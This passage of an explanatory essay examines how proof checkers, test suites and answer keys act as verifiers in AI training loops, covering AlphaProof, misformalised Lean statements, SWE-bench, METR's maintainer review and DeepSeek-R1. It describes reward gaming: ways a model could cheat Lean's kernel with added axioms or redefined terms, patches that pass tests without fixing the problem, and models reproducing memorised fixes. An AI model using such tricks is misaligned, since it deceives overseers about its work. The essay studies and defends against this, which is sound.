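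A model that trains on Lean's verdicts might also find ways around the kernel. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026), a test of language models on open conjectures, lists several. A submission could assume the result as an extra axiom, redefine a term to make the statement trivial, or slip in a result that the kernel never examined. Adamczewski's setup therefore takes only source code from the model and compiles it with a clean copy of Lean. A separate, isolated program then checks that the proof has exactly the original statement and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A second checker agreed on nearly all of one model's solutions but counted 144 instead of 147, mainly because five formal statements had an unusual defect. Such precautions matter even more in a training loop, because a trick that works once enters the training data and the model becomes more likely to repeat it.

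Even a perfectly secure checker only tests whether a proof establishes a formal statement. It therefore cannot detect a misformalisation, which is a formal statement that doesn't express what its human author meant.

### AlphaProof's training, step by step

AlphaProof is Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems in Lean. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, it and a separate geometry program together scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof as inspired by AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, given only the rules. Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaProof also uses material from people at several points.

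The starting model has 3 billion parameters and was pretrained on 300 billion tokens, according to the supplement to Hubert and colleagues' paper. People write most of the text that language models train on, so most of the information about people probably enters during pretraining, before Lean checks any proofs.

**Fine-tuning on human proofs.** The model then learned from 300,000 examples from Mathlib, the large library of mathematics that Lean's users have written. Each example pairs a proof state (the goals still open) with the next tactic in the library's proof. Training ran for 500 steps of 4,096 examples each, or about seven passes through the set. These examples show how mathematicians break up a problem and which earlier results they use. They also reflect which theorems the library's contributors thought worth including.

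**Translation.** Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes fine-tuning a Gemini language model to translate about one million problems from ordinary language into Lean. This produced 80 million formal statements, or about 80 per problem, according to a press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). People chose and worded the original problems, but the formal statements also depend on how the model interprets ordinary words, such as whether "number" includes zero.

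Checking all of these translations at one minute each would take a person more than 150 years without a break. Hubert and colleagues instead measured the translator's quality on about a hundred competition problems.

AlphaProof searches for a sequence of tactics that proves either a statement or its negation. The supplement gives a "disprove rate" of 50%, which suggests that AlphaProof tries to prove the negation in half its attempts. Not checking the translations therefore wastes some attempts, because a true statement can't be disproved.

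The developers also set weights that determine which statements the system tries again: 1 for a statement labelled "interesting", 0.1 for an undecided one, 0.001 for a fully proved one, and 0 for a disproved one. If the weights work as relative frequencies, the system returns to an interesting statement ten times as often as to an undecided one, and never returns to a disproved one. "Interesting" probably describes the system's own record on a statement, like the other three labels, rather than mathematicians' taste. The search budget starts at 250 simulated steps and grows by 17% with each failure, reaching its cap of 16,000 after 27 failures. These rules add no information about people beyond the few settings that the developers chose.

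Each verified proof or disproof the model finds supplies new pairs of proof states and tactics, and the model trains on up to 60 million of these pairs. Human-written examples from Mathlib make up 10% of the training data throughout this stage. With 4,096 examples per step, the model trains on each of the 300,000 Mathlib examples about 1,400 times in a million training steps.

In the image experiments by Ferbach and colleagues, real photographs kept a generator from drifting, but they outnumbered synthetic pictures two to one. AlphaProof has one human-written example for every nine of its own, and the proofs in the supplement do not look like a mathematician's work. One proof about an integral splits into two cases according to whether the set of real numbers is empty, and several proofs use "and" as a variable name. A human referee would probably have struck these out, but Lean accepts them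 because they break no rule.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof continues training while it works on each one. It generates millions of variants, tries to prove or disprove them, and learns from the successes until it can solve the original. Hubert and colleagues report that on a set of past IMO algebra problems, the system solved 53.1% with 12 hours on one Google AI chip per problem, and 72.6% with this extra training and 500 chip-days per problem. The share from the fine-tuning data rises to 25% in this stage, though that data now also includes samples from the main training run.

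A model generates the variants from a problem that people choose. At the 2024 contest, people also translated the six problems into formal language by hand, and two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, scored the solutions under the contest's rules. A mistranslation that hardly matters among 80 million training statements would have invalidated a solution here, because the medal depended on answering the questions the contest set.

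### Why a wrong translation can still be useful

Suppose a problem asks for a proof that 360 has exactly 24 positive divisors, and the translator leaves out "positive". The formal statement is then false, because the negative divisors bring the count to 48. AlphaProof can disprove it, and the model can learn something about counting divisors from the disproof, which is correct mathematics. If the translator writes "at least 24" instead of "exactly 24", the statement is true but easier to prove, and its proof is also valid training data.

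The retry weights limit how many attempts the system wastes on either mistake. The system never retries the first statement once it has disproved it, and almost never retries the second once it has fully proved it. Neither rule involves judging whether the translation was faithful. The developers can leave that question open because Lean checks proofs only against the formal statement. For the same reason, an accepted proof is no evidence that the formal statement expresses what the problem's author intended.

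A loop that never tries to disprove statements gets less from its mistakes. *Mathesis* (2025) gives an example in which another translator wrote the wrong range for a sum, producing a statement that was unfaithful and impossible to prove. A loop that only looks for proofs would waste every attempt on it.

Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Goedel-Prover*, built an open loop of that kind. They used two fine-tuned models to translate 928,000 problems into 1.64 million formal statements. In the first of eight rounds of expert iteration, an existing model wrote 16 proofs for each statement, Lean checked them, and the developers kept one correct proof per statement, chosen at random. Later rounds used the newly trained model in the same way. The developers eventually had proofs for more than 800,000 statements. Some of the rest are presumably just hard, but any false ones would remain unsolved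 however good the model became.

Some bad translations could also train a model in the wrong skill. If a translator introduces contradictory assumptions, any conclusion follows from them, and the quickest way to prove the statement is to find the contradiction. A model trained on many such statements may learn to look for flaws in the assumptions, which would help little on a well-posed problem.

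Human translators make these mistakes as well. In a discussion among Lean users (Zulip Chat Archive, 2022), a reader pointed out that one of OpenAI's published problems had an f in place of a g. Stanislas Polu, who worked on the project, agreed that the error made the problem much easier, but noted that the proof was still valid for the statement as published. Student contractors had written these statements, and this was not the first such error.

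Trouble starts when someone claims to have solved the original problem. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), Kim Morrison warned researchers against announcing that they had solved an IMO problem when in fact "we solve a broken problem from a poorly maintained database". Huajian Xin, to whom the warning applied, promised to correct the paper at once. Lin and colleagues similarly first counted eight solved problems in a set from the Putnam competition for university students, but dropped one after the set's creators found that that problem's statement was wrong.

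### Why unintended statements are common among the solved ones

Misformalised statements tend to be easier to prove than faithful ones, so a filter that accepts any proved statement will accept a disproportionate number of misformalised ones. Suppose 500 out of 10,000 statements are misformalised, and the system settles 80% of those. The table shows how the misformalised share of accepted statements depends on how many of the other 9,500 the system settles.

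| Share of faithful statements settled | Faithful statements settled | Misformalised statements settled | Misformalised share of everything settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 400 | 81% |
| 10% | 950 | 400 | 30% |
| 30% | 2,850 | 400 | 12% |

The translator is equally accurate in all three rows, but on problems that are very hard for the system, most of its apparent successes are proofs of mistranslated statements. This proportion falls as the system improves, although the number of mistranslated statements doesn't.

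*Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026) fits the first row. It describes a public collection of 7,559 formal statements, including 1,642 open research problems. AlphaProof and other provers regularly try to settle them, and when people inspect the results, they mostly find misformalisations. The maintainers therefore use the provers to find bad statements, which they correct and return to the collection for another attempt.

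They have fixed 291 misformalisations so far and sort them into three levels. At the translation level, the original problem is clear but the formal version does not match it. At the underspecified level, the original leaves something out, often a convention that specialists take for granted. At the source level, the original text is not what its author intended. The two most common types of error, which account for 83% of the fixes, are both translation errors.

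Corrections at the other two levels can improve the original problem. One question by the mathematician Paul Erdős, number 978 in an online catalogue, was about how often the values of a polynomial are not divisible by high powers. Repeated attempts to formalise it showed that it needed extra conditions, for example that a number k in the question is not a power of two. The catalogue now contains the corrected question.

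### AlphaProof Nexus and the nine Erdős statements

AlphaProof Nexus, described in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026), searches for a proof at run time and is not itself a training loop. The language model Gemini 3.1 Pro writes and revises proofs with feedback from Lean, but its weights stay the same. Only text carries over from one attempt to the next, such as unfinished proofs, error messages and notes on what went wrong. Developers could later train a model on the results, which would make Nexus part of a self-improvement loop.

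The system works with sketches, which are proofs that may still contain gaps marked `sorry`. It can pass a gap to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a failure message. Lean can confirm that a sketch has no errors so far, but it can't determine which of two unfinished sketches is more promising. Tsoukalas and colleagues therefore use a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, to rank sketches for plausibility, clarity and novelty. The system converts these rankings into Elo ratings, like those used in chess, and is more likely to continue working on sketches with higher ratings.

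These raters are learned judges that apply human criteria. Lean still decides whether a finished proof is correct, but the raters influence which correct proof the system reaches. They can supply some information about which correct proof people would prefer, which a proof checker leaves out. A model trained on Nexus's proofs would therefore pick up some of Gemini's criteria for a clear argument, even though only Lean accepted the final versions.

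The raters also made mistakes. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the highest-rated sketches on problems the system failed to solve. Many had moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words. Others relied on lemmas supposedly taken from published work that turned out not to exist. If a learned judge alone had decided acceptance, some of these sketches might have passed as proofs.

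A simpler version without raters or AlphaProof later solved the same nine Erdős statements, though it cost more on the hardest ones. A developer who wants to keep a model's preferences out of the training data could omit the raters and pay for more attempts.

The system settled nine of the 353 formal statements of Erdős problems then in the Formal Conjectures collection, for a few hundred dollars each. After each success, experts checked whether the Lean statement matched the original question, which was practical because there were so few to check.

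Two of the questions contained the word "density". The natural density of a set is the limit, as N grows, of the share of whole numbers up to N that belong to the set. For some sets the share keeps rising and falling and has no limit. Mathematicians then use the lower density, the lowest level the share keeps returning to, or the upper density, the highest. The formal statements of problems 125 and 741(i) used natural density, and Nexus found proofs for them. The wording then changed to "lower density" in problem 125 and "upper density" in problem 741(i), and Nexus solved the amended versions too.

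In Problem 741(i), Erdős asked, roughly, whether a set whose sums have positive density can always be split into two parts whose sums also have positive density. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Nexus disproved the claim for natural density and proved it for upper density, while the lower-density version remains open. Lean correctly accepted both results, but the answer to Erdős's question depends on which definition of density is used, and a person had to choose it.

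Adamczewski and Thomas Bloom, who runs the online catalogue of Erdős problems, point out that the nine formal statements Nexus settled belong to seven problems. They count four of the seven as unambiguously resolved. For problem 12, Nexus settled two of three parts. For problem 138, it settled a variant that Erdős also posed, but the main question is still open.

### Integer sequences and a question from Ben Green

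Tsoukalas and colleagues also tried Nexus on 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Gemini had chosen them from 2,649 candidates when prompted for interesting, non-trivial problems that were not famous, and had then translated them into Lean. Before attempting a conjecture, Nexus had to prove test lemmas showing that the formal definition of each sequence produced the right opening terms. This check catches a wrongly defined sequence, but not a mistranslated claim about a correctly defined one.

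Nexus proved 44 conjectures that people then judged to be new and correctly translated. Adamczewski takes this to mean that the reviewers checked every solved conjecture and found no misformalisations. The original wording could also mean that they discarded some solutions first. In that case, 44 is only the number that passed review, and we can infer little from it about the translator's error rate.

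In August 2026, Adamczewski tested newer language models on the same statements. With a budget of $50 per conjecture, the best model settled 147, or 30%. Adamczewski did not review the statements again and thinks some are probably wrong and easier to settle as a result. The comparison between models is probably still fair because they all had the same statements, but some of the 147 results may not answer the questions in the encyclopedia.

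The mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun proposed 37% of the conjectures. If a loop trained on this set, Lean would check only whether proofs were correct, but one person's interests would have determined more than a third of the problems.

Another case was Problem 57 on the mathematician Ben Green's list of open problems, which asks whether two sets of functions are the same. Nexus solved it for real-valued functions, but Green explained in a private message that he meant complex-valued functions. Nexus could not immediately solve that version. Numerical experiments then produced a possible counterexample. The researchers wrote a formal statement that the counterexample disproved the intended claim, and Nexus proved it.

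Choosing between real and complex values takes one bit of information. Green's message supplied it. Lean could not have supplied it, however many verdicts it gave, because both versions were legitimate problems with correct answers. Green intervened from outside the search, like the operators whose choices figure in the limit on what a loop can learn.

### How often a correct answer misses the point

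The clearest figures on this come from Aletheia, a research agent that Google DeepMind built on Gemini Deep Think. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe running it in December 2025 on 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's catalogue listed as open. Aletheia writes its solutions in ordinary mathematical language and checks them with its own language-based verifier, not a proof checker. The verifier picked out 212 solutions as potentially correct, and mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of them.

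| Verdict | Solutions | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct and an answer to the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

If a perfect proof checker had replaced Aletheia's own verifier, using formal statements that matched Aletheia's reading of each problem, it would have rejected the 137 flawed solutions and accepted the other 63. Of those 63, 50 (79%) would still not have answered the intended problem. This is close to the first row of the earlier calculation, as one might expect when nearly all the problems were too hard for the system.

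Most of the misunderstandings were about conventions. Bloom's website defines how it uses certain technical terms, but Aletheia was not given those definitions and often used another legitimate meaning. Giving it the definitions would probably have prevented many of the errors. Others were harder to avoid because the website or Erdős's papers contained mistakes.

The website had copied Problem 75, for example, accurately from a paper by Erdős, and Aletheia correctly solved the question as posted, which was not trivial. Outside experts then noticed that Erdős had misstated the question in that paper, though two other papers contained the right version. In a stronger form of the problem, the missing condition was a limit on the size of an infinite graph. A translator that followed the source word for word would have made the same mistake, because avoiding it required knowing what Erdős meant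 to ask.

Human judgement was not perfectly reliable either. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's first solution to problem 1051, and four accepted it. The fifth thought that one step relied too loosely on "standard" theorems, and the group could not settle the disagreement by discussion. Lean would have settled it by requiring a proof of the step. Proof checkers are better than people at this kind of decision, but identifying the 50 unintended answers required knowledge that no proof checker has.

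Of the 13 solutions that answered the intended question, nine were already in the published literature in some form. Feng and colleagues at one point counted as many as nine new solutions, but ended with four. They found searching for earlier solutions harder than checking the proofs, and formal verification would not have helped with that search.

### What a builder has to decide

Whether a model or a person should write the formal statements depends on what the proofs are for. A model wrote the statements for AlphaProof, which needed 80 million and could tolerate mistakes, while people wrote the six IMO statements because those had to be exact. The choice also affects what the prover learns. Lin and colleagues found that the style of a formal statement can change how well a prover does on the same problem, so they trained two translators, one on existing pairs of problems and formal statements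 and the other on translations by Anthropic's Claude. Each translator brings the style of its own training data into the loop.

The next decision is who checks that the statements mean what they should.

| Project | Who writes the statements | What checks their meaning |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof's training | A fine-tuned Gemini model | Attempts at disproof, which remove false statements |
| Goedel-Prover | Two fine-tuned models | Another language model, before the search for proofs |
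| AlphaProof Nexus on OEIS | Gemini | Test lemmas before the search, people after it |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Contributors to Formal Conjectures, and a translation program for 18 of the 68 | Bloom, before any attempt |

Language models are an easy way to check meaning, but they add a learned judge to a loop that may look purely formal. Lin and colleagues used one to test whether each statement included all the conditions of the original problem. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *FormaRL*, also used such a judge to train the translator itself. The reward combined Lean's syntax check with a language model's assessment of whether the translation matched the original. Training on only 859 unlabelled problems raised the share of correct translations on one test from 4% to 26%. Despite this large improvement, the translator was still wrong about three times out of four, so its output needs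 another check.

A formal statement can pass Lean's syntax check and even have a proof without being a good statement. *miniF2F* is a set of competition problems that researchers have used for years to compare provers. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh audited its Lean version and found systematic differences between the formal statements and the original problems.

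In Firsching and colleagues' collection, a person who knows both Lean and the relevant mathematics reviews every contribution. Contributors also prove simple facts about any new definition. These proofs serve the same purpose as software tests and, like them, can miss errors. The test statements and other basic facts make up 36.4% of the collection. The maintainers run AlphaProof on new submissions because a suspiciously quick proof may mean that the statement is missing a condition.

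Checking only the statements that a system has solved saves a lot of work, but the reviewers then know which reading the system can prove and may be tempted to accept it. With the density problems, the statements were instead changed to a reading that required new proofs. For important results, it is safer to settle the statement before a system attempts the problem. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom chose the version that best captured the spirit of each problem before any model attempted it. When mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about polynomial maps, others could confirm it against a statement that was already in the Formal Conjectures collection.

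The last decision is whether to train on corrected statements. AlphaProof's retry rule drops a disproved statement, so the system never learns what the problem was meant to say. If people correct the statement and put it back, the prover trains on a better problem, but still only on formal mathematics, so it learns little about the people who made the correction. If developers also train the translator on the original wording and the correction, the translator can learn what people tend to mean.

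As a rough estimate, if each of the 291 fixes in Formal Conjectures had selected one of 16 plausible readings, each would have supplied 4 bits of information, for a total of about 1,200 bits. Pretraining supplies far more, but these bits carry the information about intentions that Lean's verdicts lack.

Training the translator on reviewers' corrections carries the risk that worried Kumar and Garrabrant. The translator may learn what the reviewers notice as well as what mathematicians mean, so its remaining mistakes may be the ones the reviewers tend to miss. One way to limit this is to send corrections only to the translator, keep the prover on formal statements, and set aside some problems whose corrections never enter training. Reviewers who took no part in the earlier corrections can then use those problems to measure how often the translator still gets the meaning wrong.

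## When tests or answer keys decide

Few programs have a formal specification of everything they should do, so developers usually check code with tests rather than proofs. Passing the tests shows only that a program works on the cases someone chose, while a proof applies to every case its theorem covers.

### What the chosen cases leave out

Suppose a model writes a program that counts the divisors of a number. The program tries each whole number up to the square root and adds two to the count whenever one divides evenly, because divisors come in pairs. It correctly gives 6 for 12, 8 for 30 and 24 for 360, so a test suite with only those three cases accepts it. But for 36 it gives 10 instead of 9, because 6 pairs with itself and the program counts it twice. Lean would reject any proof that the program works for every positive number, because that claim is false.

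Picking test cases at random would not help much. Only 1,000 of the first million whole numbers are perfect squares, so 100 random cases miss all of them about 90% of the time. A programmer who has seen this mistake before adds 36 to the tests and catches it. Test suites can be small because people pick cases where they expect trouble, but the mistakes they don't expect stay in the training data.

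Some requirements are never written into the tests. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) describes patches (proposed changes to code) that follow the instructions, match the local style and pass every test, but break a rule of the field that nobody had written into the project. If an expert spots the violation and the team only talks about it, the next patch with the same fault will pass too, so the paper proposes recording the rejected patch together with the reason. The reason matters because two patches can produce the same output by different rules. For example, both might refund £20 on a test order, one because the parcel was late and the other because the customer is a regular.

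### How one merged change becomes a rule

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, gives an AI agent a real software problem to fix, taken from one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. In these projects, a user reports a problem as an "issue", somebody proposes a change in a "pull request", and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that each SWE-bench task takes its tests from the pull request that resolved the issue. Some tests fail before the fix and pass after it. Others pass both before and after, and catch patches that break something else. The agent sees the issue and the old code but not the tests. SWE-bench measures finished models, but a developer could use the same kind of tests as the acceptance step in a self-improvement loop, and any faults in the tests would then affect the training data.

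The maintainers judged one human change, and the tests let a program apply part of that judgment to any number of later patches. In one task, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn had noticed that a function ignored its `copy` setting. After some discussion, the maintainers added a warning that the setting was unused and would be removed in a later version, rather than making it work. The test requires that warning, word for word, so an agent that makes the setting work fails even though it has given the user a reasonable fix.

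The maintainers' decision therefore enters the loop once, as part of the verifier's rule, no matter how many patches the test later checks. The rule leaves out anything else they considered, such as whether the original change was easy to read, unless someone wrote a test for it.

Maintainers also change their minds about what their code should do. In *SWE-sweep*, Lieret, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a newer benchmark from real bug fixes and had three language models check whether the tests for each fix contradicted the project's existing tests. All three models agreed that 86% of about 9,000 candidates were free of contradictions. They rejected one from Keras, another machine-learning library, where an existing test required 16-bit numbers and its new version required 32-bit numbers for the same inputs. A loop that kept using the old test would reject code that does what the maintainers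 now want.

### Asking the maintainers again

In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of whether maintainers would accept patches that pass such tests. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI and the creators of SWE-bench screened for fair tests and clear descriptions.

METR recruited four active maintainers to review 296 AI-written changes covering 95 tasks. Two maintained scikit-learn, one the documentation tool Sphinx and one the testing tool pytest. Five models wrote the changes, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub as they would real contributions, and either accepted each one or asked for more work. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written it.

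The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR used this rate as a baseline and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score was 34 / 68, or 50%.

On average, the adjusted acceptance rates were 24.2 percentage points below the models' test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. The unadjusted gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even after allowing for noise in their decisions. METR also estimated how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model fails half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions, though METR warns that these estimates are unstable.

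The two gaps imply a rough breakdown of 100 typical attempts. About 58 passed the tests, and the maintainers would have accepted 23 of those. If they rejected sound AI changes as often as they rejected human changes that had already been merged, about 34 of the 58 were good enough. So of the 35 rejections, about 11 came from the reviewers' strictness or inconsistency and 24 from problems the tests missed.

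### Faulty code, missed purposes and noise

METR asked the maintainers for the main reason behind each rejection. Some changes didn't solve the reported problem, and others solved it but broke other code. These faulty changes passed because the tests covered too few cases. More tests could catch such faults, just as adding 36 catches the faulty divisor counter.

Other changes worked but fell short on code quality, for instance because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. A user of the software would notice nothing wrong, but the changes did not meet the needs of the people who will have to read and modify the code later. Running the program on more cases will not reveal these problems.

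These groups are not perfectly distinct. A change that "doesn't solve the problem" may do exactly what the issue literally asked for, and an objection to style may reflect one reviewer's taste. METR's reviewers also estimated how close each change was to being mergeable, which helps separate taste from substance. They put the merged human changes at 90% on average, so many of the human changes they rejected were nearly mergeable. When METR counted any change above 80% as a success, the models' adjusted scores were still only about half their test scores, so fussiness over the last details can't explain most of the gap.

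The mix of reasons for rejection changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more changes accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more that passed the tests without solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 had hardly more accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its changes now passed the tests and failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved on quality. If that pattern continues, tests of this kind will become less and less useful for improving models in a loop, because they won't detect the faults that remain.

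METR draws cautious conclusions from these results. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors revise their work after review, and METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems. The study used one benchmark and one agent program. The reviewers had no automated checks to run, the issues were old, and some reviewers may have recognised the human changes. METR also found that the gap grew by 9.6 points a year, but it considers this weak evidence, and the growth was no longer statistically significant when METR included only the leading models of each period.

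The gap also varied a lot between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so it's impossible to tell whether pytest has higher standards or just had a stricter maintainer. Training a model on that maintainer's decisions wouldn't separate the two either.

### Turning the maintainers' standards into criteria

The newest model METR tested dates from 2025. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent benchmark, meant to close the gap by spelling out what maintainers look for. More than 20 open-source developers built its 150 tasks from 36 projects for Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent. Each task took over 40 hours to build. The developers listed the faults that would stop them from merging a change, and a solution with any of these faults scores zero. When the benchmark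 appeared in June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. Stronger models have come out since.

One task is to add a function, `LOG_WARNING`, that prints every warning in a C++ program. The maintainer wants every line of a long warning to go through it. Claude Opus 4.8 usually sent the first line through the function and printed the rest directly to the error output. The result looks the same on screen, but if somebody later changes the function to write to a file, only the first line will go to the file. Tests of the program's present behaviour can't distinguish the two versions, whose behaviour differs only after such a change.

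Once the maintainer has written this down, a loop could reuse it as a rule to filter outputs. The rule covers purposes that ordinary tests leave out, but somebody had to think of it first. A language model also applies many of the quality criteria, so the filter is partly a learned judge. There is also little outside evidence on the benchmark. Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop models from training on them, and the research organisation Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Not enough info" on its page for *FrontierCode 1.1*.

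FrontierCode also grades the tests that agents write by running them on the original, broken code, where they must fail. This check takes little compute, and *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) gives a reason to use it. The study looked at changes that coding agents wrote to make software faster and that maintainers merged. In 17 of 28 cases, the accompanying tests also passed on the code before the change, so a loop that used them as its filter would accept a patch that did nothing.

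Merging was not good evidence of a speedup either. The researchers measured 30 merged changes. Eighteen delivered the promised gain on the main workload, while nine brought no significant gain or made things slower. Acceptance in those nine cases is mostly evidence that the maintainers had not measured the speed.

### Tests that reward a lucky guess

Tests can also reject good work. To build SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 of the original tasks, with three developers labelling each task. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might unfairly reject valid solutions and 38.3% for unclear descriptions. One developer's objection was enough to exclude a task, so the screening probably removed some fair tasks too. GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the screened version. It also rose within individual difficulty levels, which suggests that the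 screening mainly removed impossible tasks rather than merely hard ones.

Many unfair tests remained even after this. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). The full benchmark has 500 tasks.

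| Fault | Share of the 138 audited tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require details of one particular solution | 35.5% | A test for the code checker pylint imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task never mentions |
| The tests check things the task didn't ask for | 18.8% | The original change to the algebra library SymPy fixed three issues, and the task describes only one |
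| Other | 5.1% | |

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on *SWE-bench Verified*, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Besides having unfair tests, it consists mostly of simple bug fixes in well-known projects, as Brand and Denain had already pointed out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025).

METR found far fewer unfair rejections. Its maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and judged the tests to be wrong on only one task. The two results are compatible, mainly because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, which are likelier to have unfair tests. OpenAI also checked whether the tests could reject a valid solution, while METR checked whether they had rejected one, and a patch that fails an unfair test may be bad anyway. METR's sample was small and not random, and METR treated the figure as a rough check.

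If a test requires the name `get_annotation`, the filter keeps the solutions that happen to use it and discards equally good ones that don't. Training then makes the model more likely to produce that name, which is worse than just wasting attempts. The model has learned what one programmer decided to call a function, but nothing about what anybody wanted the function for. If a thousand names were equally plausible, the test supplied about ten bits of information, none of which is useful on the next task.

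A model that has seen the answer may not have to guess. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. One task, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. Models from Anthropic and Google could also reproduce details of the original fixes. In a loop, a filter with unfair tests would favour outputs that rely on such memory, and the rising pass rate would be mistaken for an improvement in programming ability.

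Newer benchmarks remove such tests before anyone uses them. For *SWE-sweep*, Lieret and colleagues asked the same three language models whether any reasonable fix would pass each candidate's tests. All three answered yes for 76% of the roughly 9,000 candidates. One rejected test, for the scientific library SciPy, required the exact text of an error message that the original fix had introduced. Another, for the package installer pip, required the code to return version 2.18.1 as (2, 18), though (2, 18, 1) would have been just as correct.

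A test can be strict and still be accepted if the project supplies the rule. NumPy, a library for numerical work, has a function that will not overwrite protected data, and a test requires the same behavior from a closely related function. A programmer can work out that requirement by reading the code. A strict test should therefore be judged by whether someone who had never spoken to its author could have known what it requires.

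Four people checked a sample of 50 bugs from the finished benchmark, and for each bug at least three of them agreed that the tests were fair. The sample included only bugs that the models had accepted, so this agreement doesn't show how many fair tests the models rejected. Those losses would matter in a self-improvement loop if the models tended to reject the same kind of problem.

Lu and colleagues instead let a language model adapt the tests to each solution, for instance by changing a function name. This avoids penalizing harmless differences, but the rule is no longer quite fixed, because it depends on which differences the model treats as harmless.

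### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the unread solution

An answer key avoids many of these arguments because a maths problem usually has one right answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with a filter that mainly checked whether answers were correct. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the developers started from a model that had only learned to predict text and skipped the usual training on human-written solutions. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. A program compared each final answer with the key or, for programming problems, ran the code on test cases. The model also received an equally weighted reward for putting its reasoning and answer between set markers. The GRPO algorithm then used these rewards to update the model.

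On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions grew longer, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches. The solutions were also hard to read, and some switched between English and Chinese.

DeepSeek's developers suspect that the model switched between languages because the starting model had learned mainly from Chinese and English text. The answer check gave full marks to any solution with the right final number, even one in two languages, so it did not filter out the switching.

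In a separate experiment on a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model, language mixing steadily increased during training. Simple filtering would have left it at its rate among the correct solutions. Mixed-language solutions may have been correct slightly more often, or the training algorithm may have amplified a lead that arose by chance, as Lochab and colleagues found GRPO can do among correct solutions. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

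For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the developers added a reward for readers:

language consistency = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning.

If a solution to an English question contains 900 English words and 100 Chinese words, its reward is 0.9. With this reward, the smaller model's language stayed consistent throughout training. Its mathematics results were about the same, but it did slightly worse on a coding benchmark. DeepSeek accepted the lower coding score because people prefer reasoning they can read.

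Part of the drop in performance may come from GRPO, which normally skips questions where every attempt fails. The developers added the language score to the total reward, so 16 wrong answers to the same question can have different rewards. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, so even tiny differences train the model at full strength to prefer the wrong answers with the most consistent language.

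The language reward is still a verifier, and it serves a human purpose with a simple rule. But the rule covers only language, so DeepSeek-R1 also needed people. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), human annotators filtered and corrected some of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning, which then became training data for DeepSeek-R1. At a later stage, a program selected correct solutions and discarded any that had mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code.

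DeepSeek tested the model after each stage. The table compares its accuracy on AIME with its score on ArenaHard, where a language model judges which answers to users' questions are better.

| Model | What the latest stage of training added | AIME 2024 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Rewards for answers, tests and format | 77.9% | 53.6 |
| First intermediate version | Thousands of readable, conversational examples | 59.0% | 77.0 |
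| Second | Rewards for answers, tests and consistent language | 74.0% | 73.2 |
| Third | About 800,000 examples, a fifth of them general | 78.1% | 75.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | The same kinds of rewards, plus learned judges | 79.8% | 92.3 |

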